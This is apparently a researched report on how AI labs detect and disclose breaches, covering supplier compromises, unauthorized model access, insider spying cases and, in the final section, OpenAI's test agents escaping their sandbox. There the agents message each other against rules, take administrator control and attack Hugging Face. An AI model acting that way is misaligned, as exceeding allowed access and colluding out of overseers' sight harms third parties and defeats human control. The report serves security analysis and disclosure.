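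That list doesn't settle whether Cathedral could have learned any algorithmic secrets. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 got design details from Slack alone, and the summaries do not quote Anthropic on what the exposed Slack messages contained. According to Infobae, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had already objected to running such a project from a private company's Slack.

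TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," and added that it shut off access the same day. If this is accurate, Anthropic did better than OpenAI, which by all accounts learned of its break-in from Hacktron. But "some" means the monitoring may have missed other activity, and Infobae points out that the alarm came too late to keep Cathedral from the salaries and transcripts. Anthropic also said that it had no sign of anyone else using the flaws. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that Anthropic switched off the affected programs and restored them only when their makers had confirmed repairs.

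Anthropic then complained that Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral's report partly answers these complaints by stating that the firm kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

This answer addresses how much Cathedral looked at, but the complaint was about how much it reported. A researcher can open only a few files and still leave some out of the report. An omission would matter because a lab that doesn't know what an intruder opened can't tell which customers or employees to warn. Nobody outside the two companies can judge the complaint, since neither the full report nor Anthropic's logs are public.

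Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells AI-based security services to the US government and to companies, and a frightening report about Anthropic advertises those services. Anthropic had filed for its stock-market listing hours before the news broke, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

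A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, agreed with Cathedral about the danger. The report had circulated among government agencies and raised national-security concerns. "If a bunch of kids who have just started a company can do this," the official said, "then potentially the Chinese aren't far behind." Many OpenAI employees had reasoned the same way after the 2023 hack. The argument is weaker when applied to the weights, which Cathedral did not reach. The official was also not a neutral source, since former members of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral, and three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it.

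Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, had less at stake in the dispute. He reviewed the findings at the newspaper's request and considered them serious. He thought that connecting outside programs to company systems was a problem for the whole industry, and that Anthropic could have handled it much better. He supported Cathedral on the weakness without endorsing its claims about national security.

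Infobae describes each lab as two companies, one that closely guards its models and another that pays salaries and holds meetings with the same software as any other business. It argues from the two break-ins that intruders come in through the second. This fits Anthropic's case well. It fits OpenAI's less well, because Hacktron started at a forum and ended in the repository where the company keeps its research code, which is in the guarded part of the company or at least close to it.

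UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic informed federal officials, which OpenAI did not do in 2023, but gives no date. If Anthropic went to them before the newspaper called, the government heard from both the intruder and the victim and could compare their accounts. There is no evidence that Anthropic told its staff before 26 October, although Cathedral could see their pay data. No summary mentions a notice to the customers and partners whose contact details were in the systems.

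It is also unclear who showed Cathedral's draft to the Washington Post. The draft had passed through several government offices, so the source may have been an official rather than someone at the firm. Hacktron, by contrast, published under its own name, on a date it presumably chose.

### OpenAI's new bounties and its work with Cathedral

On 2 November 2026, a week after the Washington Post's article, OpenAI raised its bounties and announced a partnership with Cathedral.

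Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI has, on average, more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. The base payment for exceptional findings is still capped at $100,000, but bonuses for clear reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

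OpenAI also published worked examples. In one, a flaw that let an attacker take over an account with a single click could earn $51,577, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). That is nearly eight times what Hacktron received for a route into accounts that needed no click, although the example includes bonuses that Hacktron might not have earned. OpenAI promised to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. It had paid Hacktron 62 days before the announcement, so the firm did not qualify.

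Higher payments should draw more researchers to OpenAI's systems and make reporting a flaw more attractive than selling it to criminals. They also give researchers more to lose if they publish without permission. Help Net Security's account of the changes mentions no new deadline by which OpenAI must let researchers publish, and no commitment by the company to announce serious findings itself.

Cathedral's researchers will join OpenAI's next internal security effort, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. They will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's systems and check whether the repairs work. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said OpenAI was "setting an important example by partnering with outside security firms". TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* also includes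 this comment.

This arrangement is probably good for OpenAI's security. A partner can spend longer inside the systems than a bounty hunter who must stop at the first confidential file, and OpenAI can agree the scope in advance instead of arguing about it afterwards. But the public may be worse informed, because security firms normally sign confidentiality agreements with their clients. It is unclear from the coverage whether Cathedral is allowed to publish what it finds at OpenAI.

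## Breaches that begin at a supplier

Cathedral reached Anthropic's data through programs that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Labs depend on many such suppliers, and an intruder who gets into one of them may get what they want without breaking into the lab's own systems. The lab then has to rely on the supplier to find out what happened.

### What suppliers hold and when they must report

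Labs pay data-labelling firms to recruit people who write and grade the examples that models learn from. To get useful work, a lab has to send the firm its tasks, instructions and marking criteria. Anyone who reads these can infer which skills the lab is trying to improve and how it measures them, so a labelling firm may hold algorithmic secrets without seeing the lab's code.

An analytics service on a lab's website receives a record of each visit, often with the visitor's name and e-mail address. Evaluation contractors need access to models before release so that they can test them. Developers also install packages, which are ready-made software that other people maintain, often for free. A package runs with the permissions of the person or machine that installs it, so a tampered one can read passwords and keys.

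When a supplier discovers an intruder, its contract with the lab usually determines how soon it must tell the lab. The event that starts the deadline matters more than the deadline's length. If the deadline runs from when the supplier suspects a breach, the lab hears early. If it runs from when the supplier confirms that the intruder took the lab's data, the lab may wait for weeks, because the supplier runs the investigation. Statutes set separate deadlines for notifying customers, but a lab cannot tell them what it does not know. Companies seldom publish these contracts, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by the dates of incidents.

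### Mixpanel, November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used platform.openai.com, the site where developers manage their access to its models. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers. The attack on Mixpanel began with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware on 9 November that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected data. OpenAI published its notice the next day and was already contacting the affected users and organisations.

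The dataset may have included users' names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites that had referred them, and their user or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the attacker had not obtained chats, requests to its models, passwords, access keys or payment details. It therefore did not advise anyone to change a password, but it warned users to expect convincing fraudulent messages. A criminal who knows the e-mail address registered to someone's OpenAI developer account can write a plausible e-mail about that account. Users received no warning until 17 days after Mixpanel noticed the attacker.

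OpenAI did not say when Mixpanel first told it about the investigation, and responsibility for the delay depends on that date. If Mixpanel told it on 10 November, OpenAI knew for two weeks that an intruder had been inside a company that held its users' names. It could not yet have written to the affected users individually, but it could have published general advice about fraudulent e-mails. If Mixpanel told it on 24 November, OpenAI acted almost immediately.

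The first version of the notice also described the victims too narrowly, as users of the developer service. On 19 December OpenAI added that the incident had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site. It said it had notified these users at the same time as everyone else, in which case the error misled the public but not the people affected.

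OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. It also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and said it was raising its requirements for all of them, though it did not say whether they would have to report breaches sooner. OpenAI correctly stressed that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", but the users had given their details to OpenAI, and most had probably never heard of Mixpanel.

### The breach at Mercor

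Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. In late March 2026, Mercor revealed that hackers had breached it.

The breach was linked to software from another supplier. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code that collected credentials in LiteLLM, a free package that connects programs to AI services and is downloaded millions of times a day. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but by then it had affected thousands of companies, according to Mercor (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

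Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to come from Mercor's Slack and internal ticketing system, along with two videos of contractors apparently talking to Mercor's AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states that the gang got in through the LiteLLM compromise. Nolan calls the gang's route unclear, but cites security researchers who believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$.

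Mercor told reporters that it had hired outside investigators and would keep communicating with customers and contractors "directly as appropriate". Its spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused their data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. That promise has no date and leaves Mercor to decide what its customers need to know.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources cited in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (early April 2026). Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the hackers had obtained its proprietary training data, and that OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

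OpenAI's assurance about user data resembles its position on the 2023 intrusion, when its executives saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken no customer information. In the Mercor breach, the main risk to the labs was exposure of their training methods. All three labs had reason not to say which methods the hackers might have seen, since a list would have told competitors what to look for in the stolen files. They could still have announced that they were investigating. Instead, the public learned of Meta's pause from unnamed sources and of OpenAI's inquiry from a spokesperson's reply to a reporter.

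Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that contractors soon filed five lawsuits alleging that Mercor could have exposed their Social Security numbers and addresses. One class action covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. Futurism also reports that Mercor does not tell its workers whose AI they are training. Workers therefore would not have known which lab to ask about their data.

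### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It thought the model was so good at finding software flaws that a general release would help hackers, so it offered the model to about 40 companies under a programme called Project Glasswing to let them repair their software first.

A handful of other people were using Mythos the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on 21 April, citing one unnamed person and documents. The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes a long extract from the report that explains how they got in.

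One of them had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, which gave that person permission to use Anthropic's models and testing software. The group found Mythos by guessing its online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Bloomberg's source said that the breach at Mercor had revealed such details. *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) quotes Shane Fry, a security executive, as saying that the users had reportedly just changed a model name.

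If that is right, Anthropic's system checked that the contractor was an approved tester but not that the approval covered Mythos. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which is consistent with this explanation. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone copied the weights, but the group could run the model despite Anthropic's restriction on it.

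Tom's Hardware overstates Mercor's part when it says that a breach there caused the one at Anthropic. The permission came from the evaluation company, and the right address would probably have been useless without it. The group also used bots to search GitHub and other public sites for details that labs had left exposed, so it might have worked out the address without Mercor's data. Still, Mercor's breach had been public for about a week when Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic could have changed its naming format in that time if it knew that the hackers had the format, but it is unclear from the coverage what Mercor had told Anthropic by then.

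Anthropic told AFP that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its suppliers' environments, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The company added that it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems.

There is no evidence that Anthropic knew about the access before Bloomberg did, and some good evidence that it did not. Anthropic's statement refers to a report, and the company did not claim to have noticed the access itself. The group had used the model regularly for two weeks, and Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A lab that knew strangers were using its most restricted model would presumably have cut them off before they could demonstrate it to a journalist. Anthropic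 might have been watching them to identify them, but it would then have had strong reason to say so once the story was out.

The group had also tried to avoid notice by keeping away from cybersecurity questions and asking Mythos for things like simple websites. To Anthropic, this may have looked like an approved tester doing ordinary work. The evaluation company was no better placed to warn anyone, since nobody had broken into its systems and the contractor's access was valid. Even a very strict duty to report breaches would have achieved little, because the company probably didn't see one.

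Bloomberg withheld the evaluation company's name for security reasons, so other labs that used the company could not tell from the article that they should check their own testers' access.

### Malicious packages at OpenAI

Two software attacks reached OpenAI in the spring of 2026, and the second infected employees' devices. The company described both in its own notices.

On 31 March attackers compromised Axios, a package that many web developers use. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version while preparing the company's Mac apps for release. The process had access to the certificate that proves to a Mac that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the malicious code probably failed to copy the certificate because of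 when it ran, but the company replaced it anyway. OpenAI told the public on 10 April and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their apps.

OpenAI blamed its own configuration. The process relied on a label that can move between versions of a component, when it should have named one exact version. OpenAI also had not set a minimum age for new packages, which makes a system refuse newer ones.

According to SecurityWeek, TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages on 11 May. TanStack is a set of tools for building web applications. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and used their access to enter some of the company's internal code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, OpenAI said that the attackers had taken a limited number of credentials but no code, and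 that it had found no sign that anyone had used the credentials.

The repositories also contained the certificates for OpenAI's apps on several operating systems, so the company replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update again, this time by 12 June. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing protections that would have blocked the TanStack download, but it said the two infected devices had not yet received them.

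OpenAI told the public about TanStack within two days of the attack, much sooner than it had told users about Mixpanel. It had less need to wait for anyone else, because the infected devices and repositories were its own and its staff could examine them directly. It also needed users to update their apps, since replacing a certificate eventually stops old versions from working, and it could hardly have asked them to do so without explaining why.

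### Shortening the wait

In the Mixpanel and Mercor breaches, each party waited for another to finish its work. OpenAI needed Mixpanel's dataset before it could identify the affected users. Mercor had hired outside investigators, its client labs wanted to know what was in the stolen files, and the contractors depended on Mercor for news. Each had a good reason to wait, since an early statement about someone else's data may turn out to be wrong. But the delays add up for customers and workers, who cannot investigate for themselves.

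Suppose a labelling firm's subcontractor has 72 hours to report a breach to the firm, the firm then has 72 hours to tell the lab, and the lab has another 72 to tell its customers. News of the breach can take nine days to reach the customers even if every company meets its deadline. If each company may also spend a week confirming the breach before its 72 hours begin, it can take a month.

A lab can shorten this delay by changing its supplier contracts. The most useful change is to count the notification deadline from when the supplier first reasonably suspects a breach. The first notice can then be brief, stating which system the intruder entered and what kinds of the lab's data it held, and the supplier can send updates at fixed intervals. The contract can also require subcontractors to notify the lab and the supplier at the same time, which would remove one of the three stages in the example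 above.

The contract should also give the lab a right to the supplier's logs and a copy of the affected data within a few days, so that it can identify victims without waiting for the supplier's final report. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Mixpanel breach within a day of receiving the affected dataset. The lab should also be free to warn its customers, its staff and the authorities without the supplier's consent, which a confidentiality clause can otherwise prevent.

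A lab should know the name of each person at an evaluation contractor who has access, and the contractor should tell the lab immediately when that person's work ends. The lab also needs to tell the contractor about incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, because a misconfiguration involving the testing firm Irregular had left a route to the open internet. Anthropic told Irregular three days later, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026).

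Early notice lets a lab disconnect the supplier or replace credentials while the investigation continues. Suppliers can fairly object that many suspicions come to nothing, and that a company with 11,000 corporate customers could alarm thousands of them over data the intruder never touched. But the notice can be confidential. A private warning from Mercor that Anthropic's naming format was among the stolen data would have been worth sending even if it had proved false, because changing the format should have taken little effort.

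Making a supplier keep to such terms is harder. A lab can threaten to leave, as Meta in effect did, but only a few firms do Mercor's kind of work at the scale the labs want. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the earlier figure. The deal was not complete, but losing one of its best-known customers had evidently not ruined the company. A fixed payment for each day of delay might work better than a threat the lab would be reluctant to carry out.

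Contracts offer little protection with free packages, because their maintainers usually promise users nothing. After the Axios attack, OpenAI began to introduce a partial substitute, a minimum age that new package versions must reach before they are installed. Other people often find malicious code within hours or days, so a lab that waits briefly can avoid much of it. The rule can also delay urgent security fixes, so the lab needs a way to make exceptions, and it will not stop malicious code that stays hidden for longer than the waiting period.

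## Employees accused of spying or theft

A lab that suspects an employee of spying or theft can search its own computers and buildings, but only investigators with a warrant can search the employee's home, phone or private cloud account. Companies therefore tend to call the police early. The police then want the investigation kept secret, because a suspect who hears of it can delete files or leave the country.

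US prosecutors can open a case with a criminal complaint, in which an investigator swears to facts that point to a crime, or with an indictment, which a grand jury approves. A judge can seal either document until the arrest. The unsealed document is then often the public's first full account, and the company did not write it and cannot tone it down. It usually contains far more detail than a press statement, but it presents only the prosecution's case and is written before the accused has answered.

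### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors' claims about his conduct remain unproven. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though his lawyers want a later date.

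According to the complaint, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on about 30 September. It was concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it on about 28 September. People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. A specialist team found the recorder while searching the room for surveillance equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

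The room had no security camera. Cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near it almost a dozen times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it, according to the Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. On 5 October he left a bag elsewhere in the office. OpenAI's security personnel found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder in it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

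OpenAI said its own AI models helped it work out who planted the recording device in its office. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The cameras and the wallet might have been enough to identify the person without the models.

OpenAI has not said publicly when it contacted the FBI. It must have done so between 30 September and 9 October, because it says it agreed the timing of Alfozan's dismissal with the bureau, and it dismissed him on the day of his arrest. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that FBI officers opened the bag, which would mean they were in the building by 5 October. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI's own personnel opened it, and its account follows the complaint more closely.

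The date OpenAI told its staff is not public either. OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access in stages, placed him on leave and took back his equipment, so his immediate colleagues may have noticed that something was wrong. The public found out on 13 October, when the court unsealed the complaint and OpenAI posted a statement on X. That was 13 days after the discovery, whereas the 2023 intrusion took at least 14 months to become public. OpenAI never reported that intrusion to the FBI, so there was no court filing.

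### What the later filings added

OpenAI said in its statement that it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That list does not include conversations, which a microphone in a meeting room would pick up.

The public learned about the recordings from prosecutors, who told the court in November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, dozens of them recordings of OpenAI meetings in September. He had allegedly uploaded some to Dropbox, made transcripts with AI and renamed the files by subject, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours and says he recorded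 the meetings over three weeks.

A recorder left in one room from 28 to 30 September could have captured at most 72 hours. If the prosecutors' figures are right, the recording had begun weeks earlier, 28 September is only the date of the last installation, and OpenAI did not notice for most of a month.

At least one of the recorded meetings was with representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also say Alfozan photographed a confidential document with the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company. That government and that company have as much reason to want to be told as a customer whose data a hacker has copied. It is not known whether OpenAI told them before the filing became public.

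Prosecutors have been less consistent about the motive. In October they described Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They argued that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. According to a court filing reported by NDTV, he had also used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, which prosecutors took as a sign that he would flee. The defence replied that he had a US citizenship interview on 6 November. It also said the ticket was prepaid, according to Forlini's (2026) *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*.

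In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. About a week later one of them told the court that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, since an engineer may have such material without having stolen it, but they leave it unclear what the government thinks he did. Judge Tse released him on a $1 million bond. The judge remarked that there was "no spy story" under discussion at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

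The allegation that Alfozan recorded meetings is based on files, footage and hardware that a jury can examine. The suggestion that he did it for Saudi Arabia is based mainly on his contacts and his searches. His lawyers describe him as just an over-curious tinkerer. Yet the government's first announcement had "Saudi National" in its title and quoted the Director of National Intelligence on foreign threats.

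### Linwei Ding and Google

The case of Linwei Ding has gone further through the courts. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. The first indictment counted more than 500 files, and a later one more than 1,000. They covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

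Prosecutors said that Ding copied the contents of the files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which kept Google's leak-detection software from recognising them, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

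Google noticed some uploads in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first. According to court documents cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, an internal investigator confronted Ding, who said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google then learned that he had presented his company to investors in China. The FBI obtained warrants to search his house and cloud account, and agents arrested him in March 2024.

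The public learned of the case from the indictment that day, about three months after Google noticed the uploads. Google said it had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement" after an investigation, but gave no date. In ABC's account, the FBI became involved only after the resignation. The referral may therefore have come quickly after Google's investigation ended, but less quickly after the first alarm.

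In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen the material for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts, because the evidence could not show that Ding had known or intended that the theft would benefit China when he took the files.

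On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Two years of supervised release will follow. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

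Outsiders can learn much more about Ding's theft from court filings than OpenAI told them about the 2023 hack. But anyone who relied on the January announcement was misinformed for seven months about the Chinese government's role in the theft, and officials publicized the correction less than the announcement.

This route to the public also depends on a prosecution. If the police decline a case, or the company prefers to deal with the employee privately, there may be no court records to unseal. The Lexington Observer's *Lexington residents outraged at sentencing in trade secrets case marred by bias* (2023) reports that lawyers for Haoyang Yu, an engineer convicted of possessing a stolen microchip design, argued that companies and former employees usually settle such disputes quickly in the civil courts. The known cases are therefore probably a minority.

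### Whether to tell colleagues

Between 30 September and 9 October, OpenAI had good reason to warn the people who worked near Alfozan. They could have held sensitive meetings elsewhere, checked other rooms for recorders, or remembered seeing someone behind a television. The danger extended beyond one room, since the second recorder turned up in another.

A general warning would have reached Alfozan too, and suspects who know they are under suspicion may flee. Ding booked his flight to Beijing soon after the interview, and Google was lucky that he was still in California in March. In an earlier case, Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

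A company that is secretly watching a suspect can alert him by removing a recording device, just as it would by e-mailing all staff. Alfozan allegedly went back to look behind the television, where he would have seen an empty port if OpenAI had simply removed the recorder. It is unclear whether the company left something in the recorder's place.

The other objection to early notice is that colleagues will guess who is under suspicion. According to Antena 3, Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a warning that mentioned Saudi Arabia would have identified him. At a lab with many Chinese-born researchers, a warning about Chinese espionage would put all of them under suspicion. Yu's case suggests this fear is reasonable. Prosecutors brought 21 charges against him, a US citizen born in China, and won a conviction on one. The judge refused to dismiss the case for selective enforcement, but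 accepted that there had been "implicit bias".

Labs can't avoid the problem by hiring only Americans. Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people because of their nationality, as the New York Times noted in its article on the 2023 intrusion, republished in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and that this came with some risks.

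A lab can reduce the conflict by warning people about the place instead of the suspect. It can close a room for maintenance, move the executives' meetings and search the whole building. Investigators can privately question the few people likely to have seen something. Most of the reason for silence is gone after an arrest, because the suspect then knows about the investigation. The lab should then tell staff which meetings someone may have recorded, as far as prosecutors allow, because only the people who spoke in them can judge what the recordings gave away.

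### Tighter access, and what staff objected to

Labs have also tried to prevent spying and theft by employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, its global head of corporate security. It has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated private meeting rooms from public ones, according to the Financial Times account that Constantin relays. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

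Internal barriers do little if a search tool answers any employee's questions. Alfozan could ask the tool, from his desk, for much of what he allegedly wanted to know about buildings, calendars and executives' travel. The tool evidently also recorded his questions, which helped the investigation, and prosecutors later quoted them. A lab could keep such records and still limit what the tool reveals to each employee.

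Staff have complained about both too little security and too much. Some had long wanted tighter controls, and a number of former employees said the recording device did not surprise them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts researchers and helps them build on each other's ideas, and restricting what teams can share reduces those benefits.

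Objections to stricter enforcement intensified around the time of Alfozan's arrest, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over how they had accessed and handled sensitive information. They denied mishandling anything or leaking to the press, and warned in an open letter that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". OpenAI called their conduct a significant breach of trust and told staff that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. No report connects the dismissals with the recording device.

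Outsiders cannot tell whether the lab or the accused employee is right, and the lab's logs might not settle it. The logs record which documents an employee opened but not why, so someone gathering documents to support a safety complaint can look much like someone gathering them to sell. A lab that acts on the logs alone will sometimes punish the wrong person. It will also discourage colleagues from coming forward, and its insider-risk team needs them to report what cameras don't record.

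## Intrusions by the labs' own AI agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools much as a person would. Labs run thousands of agents inside their own networks, where the agents can reach some of the same systems as employees. When agents break into something, the lab that launched them usually has the best record of what they did, and it doesn't have to identify a hacker or work out an employee's motive. But someone has to notice that a test has become an intrusion and tell a person with the authority to stop it.

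In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's summary of its investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

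### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work separately and without internet access. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared system, and saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. It is unclear which team saw this or whom it told.

On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents also used other people's Hugging Face accounts, through login tokens the users had accidentally exposed, and wrote files to the platform. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that it has no evidence linking this to the attack. There is no sign that anyone told Hugging Face at the time.

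A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a program probing machines across its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared system to post messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents' activity overloaded the shared system, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness they had used. On 6 July it reported the weakness to JFrog, the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents were on the internet again.

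According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, but the news had not reached the leaders. JFrog, an outside company, heard about the flaw in its product within a day, because security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws. OpenAI evidently had no routine that worked as well for reporting that its agents were cooperating against its rules.

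OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is plausible. A program that scans a network would normally alarm a security team, but agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack. A responder who traced the scan to a hacking test could easily have concluded that the test was going as planned. Someone who knew how the researchers had set up the test might have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

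Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, but they still attacked Hugging Face six days later, because staff had treated the problem as a software fault and repaired it without dealing with the agents' persistence in looking for another. But whoever stopped the run in June would have had to justify the decision to someone senior, who might then have learned about the sighting in May.

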